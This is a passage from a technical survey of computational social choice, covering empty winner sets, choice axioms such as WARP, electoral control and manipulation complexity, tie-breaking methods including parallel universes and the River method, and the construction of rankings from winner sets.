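Allowing ∅ also invalidates some standard theorems about consistent choice. Fix the votes, and let f(A) be the winner set when the candidates in A run. Three conditions relate the winners from different candidate sets:

- Property α: if x wins in A, then x also wins in every subset of A that contains x.
- Property β: if x and y both win in B, and A contains B, then either both win in A or neither does.
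- WARP, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if x wins in A and y is also in A, then x wins in every set B that contains x and in which y wins.

Plurality violates α in Profile A, where a stops winning once c withdraws. Paul Samuelson proposed WARP in economics in 1938. Under WARP, choosing x when y was available reveals x to be at least as good as y, so y should not later win while x, also available, loses.

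Amartya Sen proved in 1971 that WARP is equivalent to α and β together, assuming that f never returns ∅ for a nonempty set. Only one of the proof's three parts uses this assumption.

1. WARP implies α. Suppose x wins in A, and B is a subset of A that contains x. Pick any winner y of B. Since y is also in A, WARP implies that x wins in B.
2. WARP implies β. Suppose x and y win in B, and x wins in a larger set A. Since y won in B with x available, WARP implies that y wins in A.
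3. α and β imply WARP. Suppose x wins in A, which contains y, and y wins in B, which contains x. By α, both win in {x, y}. By β, since y wins in B, so does x.

The first part picks a winner of B, which is impossible if f(B) = ∅. Carleton and colleagues give an election system for which this step fails. If three or more candidates run, the two whose names come first alphabetically win, and otherwise nobody wins. Suppose a, b and c are the only possible candidates. Then f({a, b, c}) = {a, b}, and every smaller set has no winner. The system violates α, because a wins in {a, b, c} but not in {a, b}. It satisfies WARP, because the axiom applies only when both A and B have winners. Both must then be {a, b, c}, so the axiom holds trivially.

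The example fails if a fourth candidate d is possible. The system elects a and c from {a, c, d}, but a and b from {a, b, c}. This violates WARP because c wins in one set that contains a, but loses in another where c is available and a wins. We can repair the example by electing only the alphabetically first candidate when three or more run. Suppose x wins in A, which contains y, and y wins in B, which contains x. Then neither comes after the other in the alphabet, so they are the same candidate and WARP holds. Property α still fails, because the winner of {a, b, c} loses in {a, b}. The repaired example works for any number of candidates, so Carleton and colleagues' conclusion stands.

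Whether the equivalence fails also depends on how an author words WARP. Brandt and Harrenstein state it for sets: whenever B is a subset of A,

if f(A) ∩ B ≠ ∅, then f(A) ∩ B = f(B).

In other words, if B contains any winners of A, those are exactly the winners of B. For functions that always return a winner, the two wordings are equivalent. If ∅ is allowed, the set version is stronger. It implies α, since any winner of A who belongs to B must be in f(B), and it is still equivalent to α and β together. Both alphabetical systems violate it. An author who allows ∅ can therefore keep Sen's equivalence by using Brandt and Harrenstein's wording.

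The terminology in older papers on control can mislead readers. In 1992, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick described α in a sentence that readers could take as a definition of WARP. Hemaspaandra and colleagues later gave the name "Unique-WARP" to the condition that a sole winner remains the sole winner in every smaller set that contains them. Carleton and colleagues recommend the name "Unique-α" because the condition is a version of α. The condition works well with empty winner sets, and Condorcet voting satisfies it.

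Some theorems still fail after the wording is changed. Brandt and Harrenstein cite Arrow's 1959 result that a choice function satisfies WARP if and only if a single ranking, with ties allowed, puts the chosen options at the top of every set. If ∅ is allowed, Condorcet voting on Profile B is a counterexample. It elects a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c}, and nobody from {a, b, c}. No ranking produces these choices, but they satisfy WARP in both wordings because a candidate who beats everyone else in A also beats everyone else in any subset of A that includes that candidate, and the axiom requires nothing when A has no winner.

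Whether a rule may elect nobody also matters for Arrow's impossibility theorem, which theorists also state for choice functions. With three or more candidates, no rule that always elects someone can satisfy all of the following for every profile: its choices obey WARP; the winners from a set depend only on how voters rank its members; a candidate cannot win if every voter prefers the same available alternative; and no voter is a dictator. Condorcet voting with empty winner sets satisfies all four. But it elects nobody in exactly those profiles where majority preferences would make a winner hard to justify, so it hardly solves Arrow's problem. Still, an author who allows empty winner sets cannot cite this form of the theorem as covering every election system.

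### Voiced systems

A rule that may return no winners could reject a candidate who runs unopposed. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call an election system *voiced* if a lone candidate always wins. Plurality, approval and Condorcet voting are voiced. The Baseball Hall of Fame's rule is not, because it requires 75 percent of the vote. Curt Schilling's 71.1 percent would have fallen short even if he had been the only player on the ballot.

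The condition is easy to check, and it yields several facts about control. An election system is susceptible to a form of control if there is at least one election where the organiser can use it to change the result in the intended way. Otherwise the system is immune. Hemaspaandra and colleagues had 39 cases of immunity or susceptibility to establish, and they looked for general links between the cases before working through individual examples. In their paper, constructive control aims to make a candidate the sole winner, and destructive control aims to prevent this. They proved three facts about voiced systems:

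- Every voiced system is susceptible to constructive control by deleting candidates. Take an election between c and d. They cannot both be the sole winner, so suppose c is not. If the organiser deletes d, c runs alone and wins.
- Every voiced system is susceptible to destructive control by adding candidates. Run the same example backwards: c wins alone, and the organiser adds d.
- If a voiced system is immune to destructive control by deleting voters, it is also immune to destructive control by partitioning voters, where two groups of voters each choose finalists. Suppose c is the sole winner, and no deletion of voters can change that. Each group is what remains after deleting the other, so c is the sole winner in both. Then c is the only finalist, and wins because the system is voiced.

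The last fact does not hold for some systems that are not voiced. One such system elects the alphabetically first candidate when two or more run, and nobody when only one runs. Deleting voters never changes the result, because the system ignores the votes. But if the organiser partitions the voters, both groups choose the same finalist, who then runs unopposed and loses.

The first two facts depend on the goal of being the sole winner. For example, a system that always elects every candidate is voiced, but it has no losers, so deleting candidates cannot turn a loser into a winner.

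Later researchers reused the theorem for more complicated rules. *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (2008) applies it to a rule that combines approvals with rankings, and *Bucklin Voting is Broadly Resistant to Control* (2010) applies it to a rule that counts first places, then second places and so on until someone has a majority. Both papers check one-candidate elections instead of finding separate examples of control by deleting and by adding candidates.

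Hemaspaandra and colleagues also call a system *strongly voiced* if it elects at least one candidate whenever anyone runs, which is the traditional requirement. Plurality, veto, Borda and approval voting are strongly voiced. Condorcet voting is voiced but not strongly voiced.

Strong voicedness limits how hard destructive control can be. If c is not the sole winner under such a system, some other candidate must win, either alone or in a tie. An algorithm can therefore determine whether the organiser can stop c from winning alone by checking, for each other candidate, whether the organiser can make that candidate a winner, tied or not. With m candidates this takes at most m − 1 checks, so if there is a fast algorithm for each check, destructive control is easy as well.

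Under Condorcet voting, this method can give the wrong answer, because the organiser may succeed by leaving the election without a winner. Suppose three people vote a > b > c, one votes b > c > a, and one votes c > a > b. The Condorcet winner is a, which beats b by 4 to 1 and c by 3 to 2. An organiser who may delete two voters can remove two of the three a > b > c votes, which leaves Profile B and no winner. But no two deletions can make b win, because only one voter prefers b to a, and at least two of the four who prefer a to b remain. Nor can they make c win, because c loses to b by the same numbers. The algorithm would therefore receive two "no" answers and wrongly report that a is safe.

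### Turning any election system into one that always has a winner

Whether a complexity result still holds under the other definition depends on its logical form. A theorem about every election system is stronger if the definition allows ∅, because it covers systems that sometimes return ∅ as well as those that never do. A theorem that some election system has a certain property is weaker under that definition, because the only known example might sometimes elect nobody, and a traditional theorist would not accept it as an election system.

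A system built by Fitzsimmons and colleagues shows why ∅ can be useful in proving theorems of the second kind. For a larger proof about runoffs, they needed a system for which manipulation is NP-complete. Their system elects nobody unless exactly one person votes. If there are three or more candidates, the name of the alphabetically first one, p, encodes a logical formula, and the voter's ranking of the others encodes a choice of true or false for each variable. Seven other candidates are enough for a formula with ten variables, because they can be ranked in 5,040 orders and the formula has only 1,024 possible assignments. If the assignment makes the formula true and the voter ranks p above the alphabetically last candidate, these two candidates win. In every other election with three or more candidates, including those where the assignment makes the formula false, the result is ∅. (Elections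 with two candidates follow a separate rule, which the proof needs for the runoff.) If enough candidates run to encode an assignment, a lone manipulator can therefore make p win if and only if some assignment makes the formula true, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues convert such systems with a construction called AlwaysWinners. Let E be any election system, and reserve a candidate name s₀. Given an election (C, V), AlwaysWinners(E) works as follows:

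1. If s₀ is not in C, elect everyone in C.
2. If s₀ is in C, remove s₀ from C and from every vote.
3. Run E on the remaining candidates and votes.
4. Elect all of E's winners, together with s₀.

The result is never empty unless C is. However, E may accept any string as a candidate's name, which leaves no name free to reserve for the extra candidate. Fitzsimmons and colleagues therefore list all strings in order as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. To convert an election for E into one for the new system, they shift each candidate's name to the next string in the list, which frees s₀. Between steps 2 and 3, the new system shifts the names back so that E receives its original election, and in step 4 it shifts the winners' names forward again.

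For Profile B, let E be Condorcet voting. Moving the names up and adding s₀ at the bottom of every ballot gives the votes a > b > c > s₀, b > c > a > s₀ and c > a > b > s₀. Since s₀ is present, the new system removes it and runs Condorcet voting on Profile B, which returns ∅. It then adds s₀ to this empty set, so the winner set is {s₀}. Candidates a, b and c still lose, but the election now has a winner.

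The new system must also handle elections that nobody prepared this way. The table shows how its result for Profile B depends on who has the reserved name.

| Who is called s₀ | Election passed to Condorcet voting | Winner set |
|---|---|---|
| An extra candidate | a, b and c: no winner | {s₀} |
| Nobody | none | {a, b, c} |
| a | b against c: b wins 2 to 1 | {a, b} |
| b | a against c: c wins 2 to 1 | {b, c} |
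| c | a against b: a wins 2 to 1 | {a, c} |

The construction preserves the difficulty of manipulation when the goal is to make p a winner, tied or not. Moving the names up and adding s₀ turns any instance for E into an instance for AlwaysWinners(E), and the manipulators can make p win in one exactly when they can in the other. So if the problem is NP-complete for E, it is NP-hard for AlwaysWinners(E). If the problem has a polynomial-time algorithm for E, it also has one for AlwaysWinners(E). The answer is yes if s₀ is absent or if p is s₀. Otherwise, removing s₀ and moving the names down gives an instance that the algorithm for E can solve. The same reasoning covers bribery, adding and deleting voters, and the goal of making sure that p is not a winner.

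### What AlwaysWinners does not preserve

AlwaysWinners is a tool for proving complexity results, and the election system it produces is a very poor way to choose a winner. In the first row of the table, every voter ranks s₀ last, yet s₀ is the only winner. The new system may elect a candidate when every voter prefers another one, even if E never does.

The new system is also not neutral, meaning that it does not treat all candidates alike. The last three rows of the table contain the same symmetric votes, but the winners depend on which candidate is called s₀. This doesn't matter for the system with the encoded formula, which already depends on candidates' names, but it matters to an author who wants a neutral example. Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* that showing two problems differ is a weaker result when the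 example depends on candidates' names, and they use neutral systems whenever they show such a difference. Passing those systems through AlwaysWinners would have made them non-neutral.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues do not include control by changing the candidates in their list of attacks that carry over. An organiser who can delete candidates can make all the others win just by deleting s₀, so a problem that was hard for E can become trivial.

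The list is too broad because it includes every standard form of control by partitioning voters. The construction works if all tied winners of a group advance to the final. It fails if only a sole winner advances, because s₀ wins in both groups, so any other candidate who wins in a group ties with s₀ and neither advances from that group. Only s₀ can then reach the final, whatever E would have done.

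AlwaysWinners is useless when the goal is to make p the only winner, because p never wins alone if s₀ is in the election, and every candidate wins if it isn't.

A simpler conversion, which elects everybody whenever E elects nobody, suits that goal. If at least two candidates run, neither ∅ nor C equals {p}, so p is the sole winner under the new system exactly when p is the sole winner under E. If E is voiced, the conversion also leaves one-candidate elections unchanged. The equivalence extends to two-stage attacks if only sole winners reach the final. Unlike AlwaysWinners, this conversion needs no reserved name and keeps a neutral system neutral. It is wrong for the co-winner goal because, under Condorcet voting, it turns the three losers of Profile B into winners.

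## Breaking ties to get a single winner

An election system can output several tied winners, but a town can have only one mayor. Ties are common when few people vote and rare in large elections. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015) explain in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice* that ties matter even in large elections because one ballot can change the result only if it makes or breaks a tie. Strategic voters therefore consider only those cases, so the treatment of ties determines how they vote.

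### Why a symmetric rule cannot always pick one winner

A resolute rule always returns exactly one winner. No such rule can be both anonymous (it treats all voters alike) and neutral (it treats all candidates alike). Profile B, with the votes a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, is enough to prove it.

Suppose a rule elects a alone in Profile B, and we rename the candidates so that a becomes b, b becomes c, and c becomes a. The votes become b > c > a, c > a > b and a > b > c. If the rule is neutral, the winner is renamed too, so b must win. But these are the original three votes in a different order, so if the rule is anonymous, a must still win. Starting with b or c as the winner leads to the same contradiction.

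Freeman and colleagues prove the result using an election with no voters, where nothing distinguishes the candidates, so all of them must win. The proof from Profile B also works if elections must have at least one voter.

The impossibility concerns rules that must handle every profile. With two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule is anonymous and neutral and never ties. Under many other rules, ties are possible but exceptional. If ballots may carry fractional weights, the tied profiles under Borda or plurality have zero volume in the space of all profiles, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Freeman and colleagues call such rules essentially resolute. Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their head-to-head wins and losses, is not essentially resolute. In Profile B each candidate has one win and one loss, and changing the ballot weights slightly reverses no majority,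 so the tie remains.

### Ties in the result and ties during the count

Plurality and Borda add up points once, so a tie can appear only in the final scores. Single transferable vote (STV) removes the candidate with the fewest first-place votes, recounts, and repeats until one candidate remains. Two candidates may tie for removal in any round, and this description doesn't specify what to do then.

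Freeman and colleagues model STV as a partially specified rule, which returns for each profile either a nonempty set of candidates or a symbol meaning "undefined". Their version of STV returns one winner if no tie occurs during the count and is undefined otherwise. Completing the rule requires deciding which candidates count as tied when it is undefined, and which of them wins.

Their example is Profile A with two names exchanged. In Profile A, b and c tie for removal with two first places each. Whichever survives beats a 4 to 3, because four of the seven voters rank a last. It seems natural to treat b and c as tied for the win.

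A common alternative is to remove all tied candidates at once, which leaves a as the sole winner. Freeman and colleagues object that this makes the result extremely fragile. With 1,000 copies of each voter, a still wins. But if one of those 7,000 voters changes their first choice, only one of b and c drops out, and the other beats a by about 1,000 votes.

### A fixed order of candidates

The simplest method is to list the candidates before the election and settle every tie in favour of the tied candidate who is highest on the list. The rule is then resolute, meaning it always selects exactly one winner, so theorems about single winners apply to it. The method adds almost no work to the count.

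Breaking ties with a fixed list of candidates makes the rule non-neutral. With an alphabetical list, plurality elects a in Profile B, whichever candidate has that name. Electowiki's *Neutrality criterion* gives the familiar example of a legislature that rejects a bill when the vote is tied, which favours the status quo. If the list is instead one particular voter's ballot, such as the chair's, the rule can be neutral but is no longer anonymous.

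A complexity result can also depend on where candidate p is in the tie-breaking order. If a rule can produce ties only in its final result, putting p at the top makes p win exactly when p is in the winner set W, and putting p at the bottom makes p win exactly when W = {p}. The phrase "we break ties by a fixed order" alone does not specify which of these problems the theorem is about.

### A lottery

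Drawing lots gives no voter or candidate an advantage in advance. It avoids the impossibility because the winner no longer depends on the votes alone, but it complicates the theory. "Does p win?" has no yes-or-no answer on a tied profile, so the question becomes how likely p is to win. A ranking is also not enough to judge whether a voter gains from an insincere ballot, because a voter who ranks a > b > c may or may not prefer b for certain to a coin toss between a and c.

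An author who breaks ties by lottery also has to specify which lottery. With the four votes a > b > c, b > a > c, c > a > b and c > b > a, candidates a and b tie for removal under STV, and whichever remains receives the other's ballot and ties with c at 2 to 2. Tossing a coin at each tie elects c with probability 1/2, and a and b with probability 1/4 each. A single draw at the end among all possible winners gives each of them 1/3. Freeman and colleagues find it natural for a candidate with more ways to win to have better odds, which favours the coin tosses. However, those odds depend on how the author divides the count into steps.

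Their own proposal is to add a small random amount, drawn from a normal distribution, to the weight of every ballot and count again. The amounts are too small to elect anyone outside the tie. Doubling the electorate doesn't change the odds, and adding near-copies of a candidate only splits that candidate's chance of winning among them. The method works only with essentially resolute rules, so it can't break Copeland's tie in Profile B.

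### A second round

A runoff among the tied candidates can also break the tie. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that North Carolina and many districts of California hold a plurality runoff when candidates tie for first place in a general election, although both states settle tied primaries by lot. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a > b > c, two rank them b > a > c, and one ranks them c > b > a. Under plurality, a and b tie with two votes each, and b wins the runoff 3 to 2.

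This method costs another election and may still not produce a winner. In Profile B, if nobody votes differently, all three candidates tie in every round. Voters also have a new reason to be insincere, because the first round now decides who takes part in the second. (Papers on control face a similar choice about whether tied candidates advance from a first round, and call the two options "ties-eliminate" and "ties-promote".)

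### Parallel universes

Under parallel-universes tie-breaking, a candidate wins if at least one way of breaking the ties during the count elects that candidate. With this rule, STV gives the winner set {b, c} in Profile A.

Freeman and colleagues define it with a tree. Each node is a stage of the count, each branch is a way to continue, and each leaf is labeled with a winner. The votes determine which branches are open, and a tie leaves more than one open. The winner set contains the winners on all leaves that can be reached through open branches.

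They also prove that, for a large class of rules, this is the only completion that satisfies two conditions. First, a candidate who wins in profiles arbitrarily close to a given profile must win there too. Second, anyone who wins in a profile must also win in a non-negligible share of the profiles around it. Removing all tied candidates at once violates both. In Profile A, it excludes b and c, who win in almost all nearby profiles, and elects a, who wins nearby only if b and c stay tied.

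Parallel-universes tie-breaking preserves anonymity and neutrality, so by the argument from Profile B it cannot always produce a single winner. When it doesn't, it identifies the tied candidates, and a lottery or some other device must choose among them. A second drawback is the computation it requires.

### Ranked pairs and single transferable vote

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, takes the head-to-head results in order, largest margin first, and locks in each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked in. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. The candidate with no locked-in defeat wins. In Profile B all three margins are 1, so the results can be taken in any of six orders. The first two results lock in and the third would complete the cycle, so each of a, b and c wins under two of the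 six orders.

*The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (Brill and Fischer, 2012) compares two versions of the method. Tideman's original returns every outcome that some tie-breaking order produces, so it uses parallel-universes tie-breaking and is neutral. A later version fixes the order in advance. Brill and Fischer note that researchers in computational social choice usually study the later version, and suggest that confusion between the two may explain why nobody had settled the complexity of the original.

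With a fixed tie-breaking order, an algorithm runs the count once, which takes polynomial time. With parallel universes, it must decide whether any order elects a given candidate p. This problem is in NP because a computer can check that an order elects p by running the count. But 20 tied results have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and Brill and Fischer proved the problem NP-complete by a reduction from Boolean satisfiability. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete even with only eight voters, or any larger even number, if the number of candidates can grow.

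STV follows the same pattern. Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2025), in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets*, cite a 2009 proof by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that deciding whether some way of breaking ties elects a given candidate is NP-hard. With a fixed tie-breaking order, the winner problem for STV is P-complete. This places it among the hardest problems in P, so dividing the work among many processors probably wouldn't speed it up much. Csar and colleagues prove that the winner problem for ranked pairs with a fixed order is also P-complete. Their 2018 proof of that theorem was wrong, so the 2025 version of the paper is the one to cite.

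| Rule | Fixed tie-breaking order | Parallel universes |
|---|---|---|
| STV | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | P-complete | NP-complete |
| River | polynomial time | polynomial time |

"The winner problem for ranked pairs is in P" and "the winner problem for ranked pairs is NP-complete" are both correct, because they are about different functions. Where the winner problem is NP-complete, manipulation is at least as hard, because the winner problem is the special case with no manipulators. Choosing a winner by lottery is also hard, since nobody can draw efficiently from a set of winners that is NP-hard to compute. Tossing a coin at each tie as it arises remains easy, because the count then follows only one branch.

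A rule that doesn't process results in order also avoids the problem. Schulze's method compares the strongest chain of head-to-head wins from candidate x to candidate y with the strongest chain from y to x. It therefore doesn't need to order equal margins, ties can appear only in the result, and the full set of winners can be computed in polynomial time.

### The River method

The table's last row comes from *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, December 2025). River works like ranked pairs, skipping any result that would complete a cycle, but it also skips a result if the losing candidate already has a recorded defeat. Each candidate therefore has at most one recorded defeat, and the recorded results form a tree with the winner at the root.

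Döring and colleagues found an algorithm that computes all of River's winners under parallel universes in polynomial time, even though the same problem is hard for ranked pairs, a very similar rule. The algorithm goes through the results once, from the largest margin down, and keeps a single diagram of every result that it can't rule out in all universes. For each candidate, it tracks whether they have lost in every universe, in only some, or in none.

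The extra restriction makes this possible. Suppose x, z and d each beat y by a margin of 10, the largest in the election. Whatever order it considers these defeats in, River records exactly one and skips the other two. The algorithm can therefore conclude that y has lost in every universe, and discard all weaker results against y, without deciding which defeat came first. Ranked pairs would lock in all three and then consider the weaker results, each of which might complete a cycle, depending on earlier choices.

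Cycles of tied results need separate treatment. In Profile B, River drops whichever of the three results comes last, so for each candidate there is some order that leaves that candidate undefeated. The algorithm marks all three results as avoidable and counts a candidate as a winner if all of its recorded defeats are avoidable, so a, b and c all win.

To prove that these candidates can win, Döring and colleagues construct a tie-breaking order for each one. Starting from that candidate, they build a tree by repeatedly adding the strongest result in the diagram that reaches a new candidate. They then place the tree's results ahead of any others with the same margin. River elects the chosen candidate when run with this order, so anyone can check the claim with a single run.

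The algorithm is also fast in practice. On synthetic elections with seven or more candidates, trying every order repeatedly exceeded a 30-minute limit, both for River and for ranked pairs. The new algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds on the same elections. This comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the experiments left out methods for ranked pairs that are better than trying every order.

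River can't be used as a shortcut to find the ranked pairs winner, because the two rules can elect different candidates. River with parallel universes is also still not resolute, as Malanowski (2024) points out in *Conquering the Multiverse*, the bachelor's thesis that first proved the result. It is unclear which of River's other attractive properties hold with parallel universes. For example, near-copies of a candidate don't affect River's outcome under suitable tie-breaking, but Döring and colleagues leave open whether this is true with parallel universes.

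### Manipulating an election with a second round

Second rounds affect the manipulation problem. In the runoffs that Fitzsimmons and colleagues study, the election ends if the rule elects a single candidate. If several tie, the same rule runs again on the tied candidates alone. The manipulators know all the other votes and want a particular candidate, p, to be a winner at the end.

Under half-approval, each ballot gives one point to every candidate in its top half, rounded up. Suppose two voters have a > p > b > c and a > b > p > c, and a third wants p to win. The greedy method from the early manipulation papers puts p first and gives the remaining points to the weakest rivals, which produces p > c > b > a. Then a and p tie with two points each, and a wins the runoff by 2 to 1. The ballot p > b > c > a works better because it gives a point to b, a stronger rival, and so brings b into the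 tie. With three candidates in the runoff, each ballot gives out two points, each candidate gets two, and p is among the winners.

In a single round of half-approval, the greedy method always finds a successful ballot for one manipulator if such a ballot exists. With a runoff, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for one manipulator.

Adding a runoff also makes veto harder to manipulate. In one round, a group of manipulators just vetoes the candidates who are ahead of p, the candidate they want to win. With a runoff, deciding whether they can make p win is NP-complete. The proof is a reduction from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether one can choose k triples from a given list so that each of 3k elements appears exactly once.

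The reduction uses one candidate for each element, one for each triple, and k manipulators. Before the manipulators vote, p and all of these candidates have three vetoes each, so each manipulator can keep one candidate out of the runoff by adding a fourth. When a candidate is eliminated, each of its vetoes passes to the candidate ranked just above it on that ballot. The three voters who veto a triple each rank a different one of its elements just above it, so eliminating the triple gives each of its elements another veto. Another candidate, who always loses in the first round, passes a veto to p, which brings p to four. Each element must then also gain a veto, or it will beat p. The manipulators cannot veto the elements directly in the runoff, because they need their vetoes for k other candidates. They must instead eliminate k triples that together contain every element exactly once, which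 they can do only if an exact cover exists.

Both hardness results hold whether or not the manipulators can change their ballots for the second round. But plurality remains easy to manipulate because voting for p is always best, so these results offer no protection to the runoffs in North Carolina and California. Veto and half-approval gain some protection only when there are many candidates. For any fixed number of candidates, a program can try every way of dividing the manipulators among the possible ballots in polynomial time.

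Fitzsimmons and colleagues found no familiar rule that a runoff makes easier to manipulate, but they constructed artificial ones, using AlwaysWinners to guarantee a winner. A proof that a rule is hard to manipulate in a single round therefore does not by itself show that it is hard to manipulate with a runoff.

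## Converting between winner sets and rankings

A user may have a rule that outputs a set of winners but need a ranking, or the reverse. Most sports leagues want to rank all their teams at the end of a season, not just name a winner, as Bouyssou (2002) points out in *Monotonicity of ‘ranking by choosing’*. A committee with a ranking may only need to know who won. Taking the winners from a ranking is easy but loses the rest of the order. Building a ranking from a rule that outputs winners requires choosing a method, and the methods can disagree even about who comes first.

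### From a ranking to a winner set

The winner set of a ranking consists of the candidates on its top level. Kemeny's rule can return several rankings, so its winner set contains every candidate who comes first in at least one of them. In Profile B, the winners are a, b and c. If a winner had to come first in all of the returned rankings, Profile B would have no winner.

This conversion discards everything below the top. In an example from Lederer's *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, with the candidates renamed, five voters have a > c > b, four have b > c > a, and three have c > b > a. Ordering the candidates by their first places (5, 4 and 3) gives a > b > c. Another rule might elect the plurality winner a, delete a from every vote and hold a second plurality election for second place. Candidate c then beats b by 8 to 4, so the ranking is a > c > b. Both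 rankings give the winner set {a}, but if a turns down the job, the first rule gives it to b and the second gives it to c.

### Three ways to build a ranking

Boehmer, Bredereck and Peters (2022), in *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules*, compare three ways to build a ranking from a scoring rule:

- Score order ranks the candidates by their total points.
- Repeated winners puts the candidate with the most points first, deletes that candidate from every vote, counts again to find who comes second, and so on.
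- Repeated losers puts the candidate with the fewest points last, deletes that candidate, counts again to find who comes second to last, and so on.

Only the repeated winners method works with an election system alone. Score order also requires the points used to determine the winner set, and repeated losers requires a way to pick a loser.

In Profile A, a has three first places and b and c have two each, so score order puts a first, with b and c tied. Under repeated winners, a comes first and leaves, and b then beats c by 5 to 2, so the ranking is a > b > c. Under repeated losers, b and c tie for last place, and whichever stays then beats a. The ranking is b > a > c if c leaves and c > a > b if b leaves.

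Boehmer and colleagues represent ties by returning several strict rankings, as Kemeny's rule does. The table gives the results with plurality.

| Method | Profile A | Profile B | Lederer's twelve votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score order | a > b > c and a > c > b | all six rankings | a > b > c |
| Repeated winners | a > b > c | the three submitted rankings | a > c > b |
| Repeated losers | b > a > c and c > a > b | the three submitted rankings | b > a > c |
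| Kemeny's rule, for comparison | b > c > a | the three submitted rankings | c > b > a |

The twelve votes produce no ties at any stage, so the disagreement there comes from the methods themselves. None of the three puts c first, although c is the Condorcet winner.

Score order and repeated winners always put exactly the original rule's winners on top, so converting back gives the original winner set. Repeated losers doesn't always do this. In Profile A, it puts b or c on top instead of the plurality winner a. It is in effect a different voting rule, often with its own name. With plurality it is STV, with veto it is Coombs's rule, and with Borda it is Baldwin's rule. An author who writes about "the plurality ranking" therefore has to say which method produces it.

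### Removing tied winners together

Bouyssou studies a version of repeated winners that removes the whole winner set at each step and makes it one level of the ranking. With plurality on Profile B, this version ties all three candidates. Removing one winner at a time instead leaves only three of the six possible orders, so it keeps information that the tie loses.

Bouyssou's main example has seven candidates and uses Copeland's rule, here counting only head-to-head wins. Candidate d has five wins, b and c have four, e has three, a and g have two, and f has one. Score order gives

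d > b ~ c > e > a ~ g > f,

where ~ marks a tie. Repeated choice gives

d > c > e > a ~ g > b > f.

Candidate b drops from a tie for second place to sixth because, as d, c and e leave, it loses three of its four wins (over c, d, e and f) and keeps both defeats (to a and g).

Under repeated choice, a candidate can also rank lower after doing better. Suppose a had beaten d instead of losing to d, with every other result unchanged. Then b, c and d tie for the lead with four wins each and leave together, so the extra win moves a from above b to below b. This can't happen when candidates are ranked by score, because an extra win only adds to a's score. Bouyssou shows that some reasonable choice rules satisfy a weak form of monotonicity when used repeatedly, but sees limited hope of finding really attractive ones.

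### When the winner set is empty

Repeated choice needs a winner at every step. In Profile A, Condorcet voting first elects b and, after b is removed, elects c, who beats a by 4 to 3. The resulting ranking, b > c > a, is also the Kemeny ranking. In Profile B, Condorcet voting elects nobody, so there is nobody to remove and the procedure cannot get past the first round.

It can also get stuck after ranking only some of the candidates. If we add a candidate d at the top of all three ballots in Profile B, d comes first and the other three stay unranked.

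Bouyssou avoids the problem by requiring a choice rule to select someone from every nonempty set, a condition Hemaspaandra and colleagues call strongly voiced. Someone who wants to keep Condorcet voting could rank all the remaining candidates equally when nobody wins. This always produces a ranking, but it hides the difference between a cycle and a tie in which everybody wins.

### Which properties the rankings have

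Boehmer and colleagues compare the methods on a list of axioms, using plurality, veto and Borda points. The table below gives their findings, with one row corrected.

| Property | Score order | Repeated winners | Repeated losers | Kemeny's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the top candidate leaves the others in order | no | yes | no | yes |
| Deleting the bottom candidate leaves the others in order | no | no | yes | yes |
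| Reinforcement | yes | no | no | yes |
| A Condorcet winner always comes first | no | no | Borda only | yes |
| If most voters submit the same ranking, the rule returns it | no | plurality only | veto only | yes |
| Near-copies of a candidate don't affect the result | no | no | plurality only | no |

The first two rows follow almost directly from the definitions. Under repeated winners, deleting the top candidate skips the first round and leaves the rest of the count unchanged. Lederer explains that the first property is useful to a hiring committee, since its favourite may not be available. The second is useful for comparing AI models across several benchmarks, because adding weak models then doesn't change the order of the strong ones.

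In the corrected row, reinforcement, Boehmer and colleagues originally marked every method as satisfying the axiom, but Lederer proves that repeated winners and repeated losers fail it whatever scoring rule they use. The 2026 journal version of Boehmer and colleagues' paper, in *Theory and Decision*, doesn't explain the change but does report the failure, so it is the version to cite.

Seven voters are enough to show that repeated winners with plurality is not reinforcing. Suppose one group has the votes a > b > c and b > a > c, and a second group has two votes for a > c > b, two for b > a > c and one for c > a > b. The method returns a > b > c and b > a > c for the first group, and a > c > b and b > a > c for the second. Only b > a > c is in both results, so a reinforcing rule would return it alone for all seven voters. But in the joint election a and b tie with three first places each,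 so the method also returns a > b > c.

A weaker condition, which Lederer calls quasi-reinforcement, still holds. If every ranking returned for one group is also returned for the other, the joint election returns exactly the first group's rankings. This covers every case in which one group has a single best ranking and the other group shares it, so the failure can occur only when both groups have ties.

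Some of these properties single out one rule. In *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, Freeman, Brill and Conitzer characterize the class of repeated losers. Within that class, STV is the only rule unaffected by near-copies of a candidate, Coombs's rule is the only one that always outputs a ranking shared by a majority of voters, and Baldwin's rule is the only one that always puts a Condorcet winner first. Their result for the whole class relies on a version of reinforcement that applies only to last place, which Lederer finds unconvincing. Lederer's theorem about STV instead uses quasi-reinforcement and a condition that protects minorities. Under that condition, when there are m candidates, a candidate whom more than 1/m of the voters rank first never comes last.

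Kemeny's rule does well in the table, but the table doesn't show how sensitive the rule can be to small changes in the ballots. Lederer cites an example in which one swap at the bottom of one ballot almost reverses Kemeny's ranking. Under repeated winners with plurality, such a swap can't change who comes first, because the first round counts only first places.

### How close the rankings come to Kemeny's

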